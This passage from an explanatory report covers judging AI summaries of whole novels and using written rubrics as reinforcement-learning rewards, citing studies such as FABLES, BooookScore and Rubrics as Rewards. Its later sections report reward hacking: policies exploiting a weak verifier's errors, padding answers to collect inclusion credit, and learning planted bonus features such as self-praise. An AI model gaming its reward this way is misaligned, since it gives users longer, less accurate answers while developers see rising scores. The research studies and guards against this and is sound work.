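This happens partly because errors accumulate. If each level of a typical four-level tree keeps 95 per cent of the important facts it receives, the final summary keeps 0.95⁴, or 81 per cent, of those in the book. If each level keeps 90 per cent, it keeps only 66 per cent. A labeler who checks one node sees only the loss at that level.

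The instructions to labelers made it harder to correct errors. Labelers judged each summary against the text the model had received, which above the bottom level consisted of other summaries. At the bottom level, where the model saw only part of the chapter, it turned the request for a dance in *Pride and Prejudice* into a marriage proposal. A labeler one level up would see only the proposal, and under the instructions would have to rate a summary that repeated it as accurate and one that mentioned a dance as wrong.

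Wu and colleagues considered letting labelers and the model consult the original text when a summary was confusing or contradictory. The reward at the top of the tree would then have measured how well the summary represented the book. They chose the simpler version because their models could not take in enough text and consulting the original would have made the labelers' task harder.

Even when nobody makes a mistake, the lower-level summaries leave out early clues and small details that matter only in the context of the whole book. A program that learned how to split up the task might go back to find a missed clue, but this may not help with a theme spread thinly over many chapters. Wu and colleagues concede that decomposition may be a fundamental limitation for such books, and they leave open which tasks it suits.

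Poor summaries lower in the tree also make human judgements less reliable. Labelers agreed with each other less often when the text they received was less coherent, so the comparisons became noisier towards the top, where a mistake affects the whole summary.

This may be why training on the whole tree did not improve results. Models trained only on the opening part of each tree did about as well on whole books, and the last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers suggest several other causes, including poorly chosen training settings and too little training on passages at the bottom of the tree. They could not rule out a bug or chance variation between training runs.

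Reinforcement learning also produced odd habits. At one stage the model had a strong tendency to begin summaries by saying that somebody "reflects". The researchers therefore started each new round of reinforcement learning from the latest imitation model rather than from the model produced by the previous round.

This evidence comes from one project that used a weak model by current standards, so it does not show how much decomposition itself harmed the summaries. A better model might resolve more references from the same short passage, but it still could not recognise a clue whose meaning depends on a chapter it has not seen.

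### Models that can read the whole book

Current models can take in far more text at once. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarise 150 novels with an average length of 147,000 tokens. The longest novel had 488,000 tokens, and each model could take in more than 500,000. Developers no longer have to cut up a novel for a model to summarise it, but a person still has to know the novel to judge the summary.

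In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) found such judges inexpensively by hiring 14 people who had already read recent books for pleasure. The 26 books were nearly all published in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have seen other people's summaries of them. Five models summarised each book, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 separate claims. For each claim, a reader decided whether it was faithful to the book, gave reasons, and quoted evidence where possible. Readers also commented on each summary as a whole.

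All five models summarised the books in chunks where necessary and merged the results, but the chunks differed greatly in size:

| Model | Chunk size in tokens | Faithful claims | Unfaithful claims | Summaries criticised for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 2.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 4.6% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 7.6% | 80.8% |
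| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 11.3% | 84.6% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 11.5% | 65.4% |

The remaining claims were partly supported or impossible to verify. Every claim was faithful in only four or five of the 130 summaries (the paper gives both counts).

Larger chunks did not guarantee better summaries. GPT-4 Turbo received up to 100,000 tokens at a time but was no more faithful than GPT-4, which received about 2,000, and readers criticised it more often for omissions. However, the two models with large chunks had fewer problems with the order of events. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much chunk size mattered. Current models probably make fewer errors than these did, so the percentages are a poor guide to summaries written in 2026.

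The false claims were often plausible. One summary of the fantasy novel *Divine Rivals* stated that Roman's father was pressing him to join the family business. In the book, the father bribes people to get Roman his dream job. The same summary ended by reporting the author's thanks to her agent, editors and cover designer. About half of the false claims that Kim and colleagues analysed required indirect reasoning to refute, because no sentence in the book directly contradicted them.

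Reading the whole book at once also seems to have changed which parts a model overemphasises. OpenAI's 2021 model focused too much on early material. In Kim and colleagues' study, at least 20 per cent of Claude 3 Opus's summaries overemphasised the ending. Hicke and colleagues also found an emphasis on endings in the newer models when they matched each summary sentence to the chapters it describes and compared the pattern with Wikipedia's plot summaries. Wikipedia's balance isn't necessarily right, but the difference gives developers something specific to check.

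Models can seem better at reading than they are when they summarise famous books, because they may already remember them. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that models wrote from the full text of 25 well-known books with summaries they wrote from memory. The language models used as judges usually rated the summaries based on the text higher, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and some others, they often rated the ones from memory higher. Human experts might have ranked the summaries differently. Even so, a high score on a classic doesn't show that a model can summarise a book nobody has written about. OpenAI's researchers found the same problem in 2021. When they changed names in a Harry Potter book, their model still put Voldemort's original name in the summary.

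### Reading once and judging many times

The readers in Kim and colleagues' study took about 11 hours to check five summaries of a book they already knew. This makes it possible to separate the cost of judging from the cost of reading. If reading takes 12 hours, as it did for OpenAI's labelers, and each summary takes another 2.2 hours to check, the time per summary is:

hours per summary = 12 / n + 2.2

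where n is the number of summaries that one reader checks for the same book.

| Summaries per reader | Reading time per summary | Checking time per summary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 hours | 2.2 hours | 14.2 hours |
| 5 | 2.4 hours | 2.2 hours | 4.6 hours |
| 50 | 0.2 hours | 2.2 hours | 2.4 hours |

Reading the book takes most of the time for a single summary, but checking takes most of it as the number of summaries grows. Checking 10,000 whole-book summaries this way would take 22,000 hours, even if every reader already knew the book. These figures are rough because the two studies used different books and different people.

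Readers spent much of their checking time finding evidence. One could tell immediately whether a claim about a book's themes was true but had trouble choosing a quotation to prove it. Another said that an accurate citation for claims about writing style would be the whole book. A reader who only had to pick the better of two summaries from memory would be much faster, but might overlook small errors.

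Kim and colleagues paid readers $200 to check each set of five summaries, or $40 per summary. Generating all 130 summaries cost about $288, or $2.20 each. Checking a summary therefore cost about 18 times as much as producing it, not counting the hours the readers had already spent reading the book for pleasure. Checking also depends on finding readers for each particular book. A second reader checked 115 claims from two books and agreed with the first on 91 per cent of them, but finding two readers for every book would have been too difficult and expensive.

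The cost also depends on what people are asked to judge. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark confusing passages in GPT-4's summaries of 100 recent books. The annotators were judging only coherence, so they didn't read the books. Judging each summary took about 30 minutes and cost $15. Coherence is therefore much cheaper to judge than accuracy, and a developer with a limited budget may be tempted to reward coherence and neglect accuracy.

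### Automatic scores for whole books

Counting shared words is even less useful for whole books than for Reddit posts. Hicke and colleagues compared the models' summaries with Wikipedia's using BLEU, which measures shared words and word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. The models' average scores ranged from 1.9 to 6.8 when both summaries were of the same novel, while pairs of Wikipedia summaries of different novels averaged 1.2. A reward based on BLEU would therefore barely distinguish a summary of the right book from a summary of the wrong one.

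Word-based methods had trouble even identifying which chapter a summary sentence was about. Two experts matched the sentences of four plot summaries to chapters, and the researchers scored several automatic methods against the experts' answers using F1, the same balance of precision and recall as in ROUGE. A method based on shared words scored 22 out of 100, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88. Even this first step in checking a sentence therefore requires a language model.

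Wu and colleagues also tested OpenAI's models on BookSum, a collection of well-known books with reference summaries. A program that used the reference summary to choose sentences from the book scored 46.6 on ROUGE-1, higher than the 43.2 of OpenAI's best model. On BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's representations of their words, OpenAI's two 175-billion-parameter models scored more than twice as high as the program. Two automatic scores can therefore rank the same summaries in opposite orders, and the developer still needs human judgement to decide which score to trust.

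Language models can judge coherence fairly well. In Chang and colleagues' method, GPT-4 reads a summary sentence by sentence and looks for eight kinds of problem, such as a character who appears without explanation or an event with no apparent cause. The score is:

BooookScore = sentences with no problem / all sentences

Other people considered 78.2 per cent of GPT-4's complaints about the summaries justified, compared with 79.7 per cent of human annotators' complaints. Two sets of summaries scored 82.4 and 90.8 based on GPT-4's complaints, and 82.1 and 89.4 based on the annotators'. Chang and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4 as the judge saved them $15,000 and 500 hours.

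A high score doesn't mean people will prefer the summary. Chang and colleagues compared merged summaries, produced in much the same way as OpenAI's, with summaries that GPT-4 had updated as it went through the book. The merged summaries were more coherent, but annotators preferred the updated ones for their level of detail 83 per cent of the time. Overall, they preferred the merged summaries by only 54 per cent to 44. The score also doesn't measure accuracy, so a fluent summary of a different novel could get a perfect score.

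Checking accuracy proved much harder to automate. Kim and colleagues asked language models to verify 723 claims about seven books. Readers had marked 69 of the claims as unfaithful. Claude 3 Opus, given the whole book, performed best, with an F1 score of 0.58 for detecting unfaithful claims. If its precision and recall were equal, then for every 100 unfaithful claims it would miss 42 and wrongly reject 42 faithful ones.

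The other results show that a judge needs more than a few excerpts from the book. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.39 with the whole book, 0.25 with five passages selected by a search program, and 0.26 with the evidence that human readers had quoted. Those quotations were often short and full of pronouns, so they made little sense to anyone who didn't know the book. This is a problem for the proposal that a summariser should cite a passage for every claim. A citation can save a judge from searching, but a short passage may not contain enough to check the claim.

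The automatic checks cost almost as much as the human ones. Running Claude 3 Opus on the 723 claims cost about $1,070, or $1.48 per claim, compared with about $1.65 per claim for the readers. The model was expensive because it processed the entire book again for each claim. These are 2024 prices, and a developer could now reduce the cost by checking many claims in one pass. For training, the errors that the judge misses matter more than the price. About three quarters of the false claims that the models accepted required evidence from several parts of the book, compared with 63 per cent of all false claims. A policy trained on such a judge's verdicts could earn a high reward by replacing obvious mistakes with ones that are harder to trace.

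Newer models may be much better judges, but to measure their accuracy, somebody still has to know which claims are false. *LongNovel* (2026), a test of whether models can detect invented content in summaries of Chinese and English novels, reduces this work by planting many of the errors. Annotators wrote and revised summaries of short sections of 29 Chinese novels, while the researchers used existing chapter summaries for the English texts. Language models then rewrote some of the summaries to include wrong names, reversed causes or invented events, so nobody had to search the novel to find the error. Other examples contain mistakes that models had made naturally, and three other models decided which summaries to label as false.

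The source texts range from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Two people checked 204 of the 600 test summaries, with a false version and a true one side by side, and their agreement was 0.902. Seeing both versions makes the task easier, because the difference between them shows where the error might be. A judge scoring summaries during training would usually have no true version to compare against. The test was still challenging for the models in the study, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though both now have stronger successors.

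### Using models to help people judge

OpenAI's experiment tested model-assisted evaluation, since labelers in the upper part of the tree relied on a model's summaries of text they had not read. This is a simple form of the recursive reward modelling that Leike and colleagues had proposed. It let labelers judge summaries of long stretches of a book in minutes, but the lower ratings from people who had read the whole book suggest that the labelers missed a lot. A more direct test would have two groups judge the same summary, one after reading the book and the other with only a model's help.

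A person can also use the tree to trace a surprising statement in a summary back to the passage it came from. This works well for an isolated fact, such as a marriage, but a claim about the novel's theme may have no single source.

In 2021, Wu and colleagues also asked their model 100 specific questions about books and film scripts. Each question required running the whole procedure on the entire text again, with the question added at every node. They judged that 29 of the final texts contained a correct answer, compared with 10 of the ordinary summaries. The sample is small and the researchers graded the answers themselves, but the result still suggests that a judge with a particular doubt should ask about it directly, because a general summary often omits the relevant detail.

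A model can also divide up the judge's work. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4 to split summaries into claims so that readers could concentrate on one claim at a time, although the readers still had to know the book. The researchers checked 100 of the claims and found none that added to the summary or misstated it. In a separate check of 20 summaries, GPT-4 had left out 3.8 per cent of the sentences, mostly vague statements that added nothing to the plot.

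In Chang and colleagues' study, having a person check a reported error cost about a tenth as much as finding one. Finding 1,193 errors cost about $3,000, or $2.50 each. Checking 1,659 reported errors, some found by people and some by GPT-4, cost $419, or 25 cents each. Training could use this difference by having a model search for errors and a person decide which ones are real.

However, these checks measure only whether the reported problems are real. Chang and colleagues did not measure how many problems the annotators and GPT-4 both missed, because several people would have had to go through every summary. Judging accuracy and coverage would also require someone who knows the book.

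## Written rubrics as rewards for open-ended answers

A reader who knows a novel needs about two hours to check one summary of it, and training produces thousands of summaries. A rubric lets developers reuse human knowledge of the novel, because a verifier can mark every summary against the same list of criteria.

In 2025 and 2026, rubrics brought hand-written rewards back to tasks that had seemed to need a learned reward model. Developers had already succeeded with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares the answer to a maths problem with the known solution or runs tests on a piece of code. Most questions people ask a language model can't be checked this way. Reward models can cover such questions, but they need many human comparisons and often learn to favour length or formatting. By then, language models had become good enough to check whether an answer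 met criteria written in ordinary language. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, points out that rubrics can help even when a program can check the answer, because a reward for the final answer ignores the reasoning that led to it.

### The reward formula

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, define the reward as the weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets:

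r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the verifier marks that criterion as met and 0 otherwise. A maths problem with a known solution is the special case with a single criterion.

Some rubrics also list faults and give them negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that gives credit for avoiding them:

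R = (Σ₊ w × g + Σ₋ |w| × (1 − g)) / Σ |w|

Σ₊ sums over the criteria with positive weights, and Σ₋ sums over those with negative weights. The verifier sets g to 1 if the criterion is true of the answer.

Suppose Summary A of *Pride and Prejudice* includes a fight between Mr Bennet and Wickham that never happens in the novel. Summary B is accurate but leaves out Charlotte's marriage, which Summary A mentions.

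| Criterion | Weight | True of A? | True of B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduces the Bennet family | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Reports that Elizabeth refuses Darcy's first proposal | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains why her opinion of him changes | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions Charlotte's marriage to Mr Collins | 1 | Yes | No |
| Contains an invented event | −3 | Yes | No |

Without the last criterion, A scores 7/7 and B scores 6/7, so training favours the summary with the invented fight. With it, the scores are:

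A: (7 + 0) / 10 = 0.7

B: (6 + 3) / 10 = 0.9

The order is now right only because whoever wrote the rubric expected the model to invent events. A truthful summary that met the four positive criteria but repeated every sentence three times would score 10/10. The verifier also has to detect that the fight is invented, and the models Kim and colleagues tested on whole books missed many false claims.

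HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, subtracts points for faults and divides by the total positive points available. A would get (7 − 3)/7, or 0.57, and B would get 0.86. A blank page would get 0, but the other formula gives it 0.3 for not inventing anything. Both formulas rank answers to any one prompt in the same order, so the choice hardly affects training that compares answers to the same prompt, but it does change a model's reported score. When Mahmoud and colleagues scored an untrained model's HealthBench answers both ways, it got 0.21 with HealthBench's formula and 0.47 with their own.

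### Gains over a judge without a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Other language models were given a reference answer to each question and wrote rubrics averaging 7.5 criteria. Qwen wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them.

For comparison, the researchers trained another model with GPT-4o-mini simply rating each answer from 1 to 10. The best rubric-trained model scored up to 31 per cent higher than that model on HealthBench, and up to 7 per cent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative gains, not percentage points.

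In the most successful method, the judge read the criteria and gave the whole answer one score from 1 to 10, rather than calculating a weighted share. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weighted sums could be brittle and hard to tune. When they removed labels such as "essential" and "optional" in a separate test, the HealthBench score rose slightly, from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent. Using a single list of general criteria for every question did worse, because it missed what each question needed. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from the specific knowledge in the criteria rather than from the weights.

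The HealthBench comparison has a weakness because GPT-4o-mini marked both the training and test answers. A policy that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's marking mistakes would also have done well on the test. The gain on multiple-choice questions is smaller but harder to explain this way.

### Credit that stronger judges reject

Mahmoud and colleagues found that policies do exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. They trained a closely related 7-billion-parameter model separately on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. Three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked answers to 300 test questions in each subject using the same rubrics, but their marks were not used in training.

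Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the verifier had started to credit since the previous check. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three reference judges rejected. For example, if the policy gains credit for criteria worth 20 points and all three judges reject criteria worth 9 of those points, the share is 45 per cent.

| Subject | Verifier | Agreement with reference judges before training | Newly credited criteria that all three rejected |
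|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | Stayed at 19–28% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising while the reference judges' scores levelled off. Part of the increase in rejected credit could be harmless, because random marking errors account for more of a policy's new credit once it stops improving. But random errors in both directions would not keep raising the total reward.

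When GPT-4o-mini was the grader in training, the medical model's HealthBench score, as judged by GPT-4.1, rose from 21.4 to 29.3 per cent and then fell to 27.7. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same rise and fall with an over-optimised reward model. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training grader, the model finished at 31.6 per cent. Medical models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini about as much as the smaller one did.

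The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe why verifiers had wrongly credited each of 53,447 criteria. In 36 per cent of cases, the verifier gave full credit to an answer that met only part of the criterion. If a criterion required a summary to report Elizabeth's refusal and explain it, the verifier would accept the refusal alone. In 35 per cent, it gave credit for something the answer didn't state, for instance by inferring that Wickham had lied from a remark that he was unreliable. In the remaining 29 per cent, it accepted too loose a match. A summary that only mentioned a letter from Darcy might get credit for explaining what was in it.

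GPT-4o-mini, the weaker verifier, made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

The reference judges are also language models and may share mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their marks with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each subject, using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for passes and fails. The three judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and GPT-OSS-120B, the strong verifier, scored about 80. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. It was only four to six points worse than the strong verifier on a fixed set of answers, but using it as a reward produced far more false credit. A developer who tested both on existing answers could easily have concluded that the cheaper GPT-4o-mini was good enough.

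The training reward also didn't indicate when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a stopping signal that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to do what the rubric describes without being prompted. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the point where the reference judges' scores peaked.

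In the same experiment, the policy learned little of the rubric. The untrained medical model earned 25 per cent of the available credit from the reference judges, and 75 per cent when its instructions included the criteria. Training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge never raised the score without the criteria above 38 per cent. Someone who already has a rubric for a particular book would apparently do better to put it in the prompt than to train on it, so training matters for books that have no rubric yet.

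### Higher marks for worse answers

Even a verifier that makes no mistakes can only mark the criteria on the list. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore compared the medical model trained under GPT-OSS-120B with the same model before training. When the reference judges used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. Their average ratings without the rubrics, from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

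| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a format, and less than 9 per cent was for avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the share of credit earned for including things rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share earned for avoiding faults fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.

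This looks like the pattern in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, where optimisation sacrifices whatever the proxy leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational, since they did not train a model on rubrics with a different balance. Their explanation is still plausible, because a person can list the facts that should appear in an answer but not all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble.

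The judges' preference for the untrained model depends partly on their instructions. The researchers told them to pay special attention to factual correctness and score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Judges with other instructions might have valued the extra detail more. The comparison with human experts covered individual criteria, so it does not show whether physicians would have preferred the shorter answers. The researchers also trained only one model in each condition. These limits make the size of the reversal uncertain, but all three judges rated the trained model's answers as less accurate and less concise.

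### Planting a fault in the judge

A real judge has several biases at once, which makes it difficult to work out which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by adding a known bias themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

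The bonus is 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and 0 if not. The researchers tried four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each one, both on medical conversations and on a set of instruction-following tasks.

The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction tasks and the fixed format in medical answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy rarely produced these features by chance, so training had little to reinforce. This fits Turner's argument that a policy learns an exploit only if it has tried it.

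Blessings began to take over medical answers at about step 68, but self-praise did so only at about step 460. Features that already tended to occur in good answers spread sooner, probably because training reinforced them along with the good answers. Self-praise did the most damage in medicine. Training with the ordinary reward raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

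These runs give better evidence of cause than most of the recorded failures, because only the bonus changed. They don't show how common or how large such biases are in real judges. Researchers can also use them to test methods for catching the problem early. Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches the training logs, without seeing the bonus, for differences between early and late answers. In all six runs, it located the start of the exploitation to within a few steps of the reference range. Monitors that looked at each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six.

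### Making a rubric harder to exploit

Developers can revise the rubric during training. Mahmoud and colleagues describe methods that compare pairs of answers and use the differences to update the criteria. This is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal to keep updating the proxy. It is the most direct response to a flaw that nobody foresaw, but the person or model comparing the answers still has to recognise the flaw. If that person or model does not know that Mr Bennet never fought Wickham, the rubric will stay as it was. Mahmoud and colleagues call revising the rubric during training a natural next step, but they did not test it.

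Adding negative criteria at the start is simpler, and the worked example shows that a single one can reverse a ranking. But when Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write criteria for likely pitfalls, their trained policy scored 37.2 per cent on HealthBench with or without them. The researchers suggest that predicting a model's most common or serious mistakes often takes human intuition and expertise. A person who has watched the policy fail can write better criteria, but this takes more human work.

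In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave the rubric unchanged but ignore a random part of it at each training step. All answers to a prompt are marked on the same remaining criteria, so they stay comparable. The method adds no calls to the judge. They reason that many criteria, such as "well-organized", recur across prompts, and a policy can satisfy them all with one template. If such a criterion sometimes disappears, training rewards the template less consistently.

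They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much, to mark answers to separate test questions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Claude's scores were:

| Test | Training | Peak score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| HealthBench-Hard | About half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
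| ResearchQA | Full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| ResearchQA | About half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it, and it barely changed the peak. A developer who could stop training at the right moment would therefore gain little from dropout, but in practice that moment is hard to identify without using the stronger judge. Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria gave slightly worse results on the medical test than dropping none.

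Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, which weaken the method. If two criteria describe the same thing and each has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, both disappear in only 25 per cent of steps. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a whole. But dropout can't supply a criterion that the full rubric lacks, such as a penalty for invented events.

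Yang and colleagues' results support the earlier finding that policies exploit GPT-4o-mini, but they come from one training run per condition. The two studies are also not fully independent, because Yang and colleagues used the same collection of rubrics as Mahmoud's team, and several of them work at Scale AI, as do Mahmoud, Gunjal and their colleagues.

Code can do some of the marking. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model copies a value from the answer, such as a time or a number, and ordinary code compares it with the correct one. The model is not given the correct value, so it can't fill in a value that the answer left out. A judge marks the criteria that depend on meaning. On questions about images, this method raised the average score over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with rewarding only the final answer.

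Code could confirm that a summary of *Pride and Prejudice* has Charlotte marrying Mr Collins, but the reasons Elizabeth changes her mind give the model no value to copy out for the code to check. A designer could have the model extract "yes" or "no" for whether the summary explains those reasons, and have code check for "yes", but Yu and colleagues rule this out because the model would then be making the judgement.

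They also set the reward to zero if an answer fails an essential criterion. If having no invented events were essential, summary A would score 0 instead of 0.7. This prevents good qualities elsewhere from outweighing a serious error, as long as the designer has listed the error and the verifier detects it.

### Who writes the criteria

Rubrics can take a lot of expert work. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria. That averages about 185 criteria and 19 conversations per physician. *ClinConsensus* (2026) introduces a Chinese set of 2,500 clinical cases with 30 criteria each. Physicians curated the 75,000 criteria.

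If we assume, purely for illustration, that each criterion takes five minutes and an hour of work costs $100, HealthBench's criteria would have taken about 4,000 hours and cost about $400,000. Physicians then need to check that the automatic marking agrees with theirs.

Language models can write criteria in much larger numbers. Gunjal and colleagues' medical set alone has about 155,000, more than three times as many as HealthBench. To see how good such criteria are, they trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts with different rewards and tested them on 1,000 others:

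| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model's rubrics were about as useful as the physicians' when the model had a reference answer to work from. This is impressive because the test used criteria that physicians had written, which should have favoured the physicians' rubrics. The score was almost four points lower when the model had no reference answers. Different models wrote rubrics of fairly similar value without them, with scores from 31.1 to 34.2 per cent. The policy was small, and a more capable one might need better criteria to keep improving.

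A reference answer does not guarantee a good rubric. One of Gunjal and colleagues' science questions is about how well boric acid dissolves in two liquids, and its reference answer is a single sentence naming the better solvent. The model wrote criteria worth 24 positive points, only 5 of them for that fact. Another 4 were for explaining the effect of "immulcifiers", a word in the question that is probably a misspelling of "emulsifiers". An answer that pointed out the mistake could score lower than one that treated the word as a real term.

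For whole books, a rubric could greatly reduce the time people spend judging summaries. Suppose a labeler reads a novel in 12 hours and then writes 30 criteria at five minutes each. The rubric takes 14.5 hours to produce, and a verifier can then apply it to any number of summaries of that novel. Rubrics for 100 novels would take 1,450 hours, compared with about 22,000 hours to check 100 summaries of each novel by hand.

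The saving depends on a verifier that can reliably judge whether a summary meets each criterion, including any about invented events. Most of the 14.5 hours is spent reading, so having a model draft the criteria saves little time if a person still has to read the novel to check them. A model could draft them from an existing summary, but for a new novel someone first has to read the book and write a summary.
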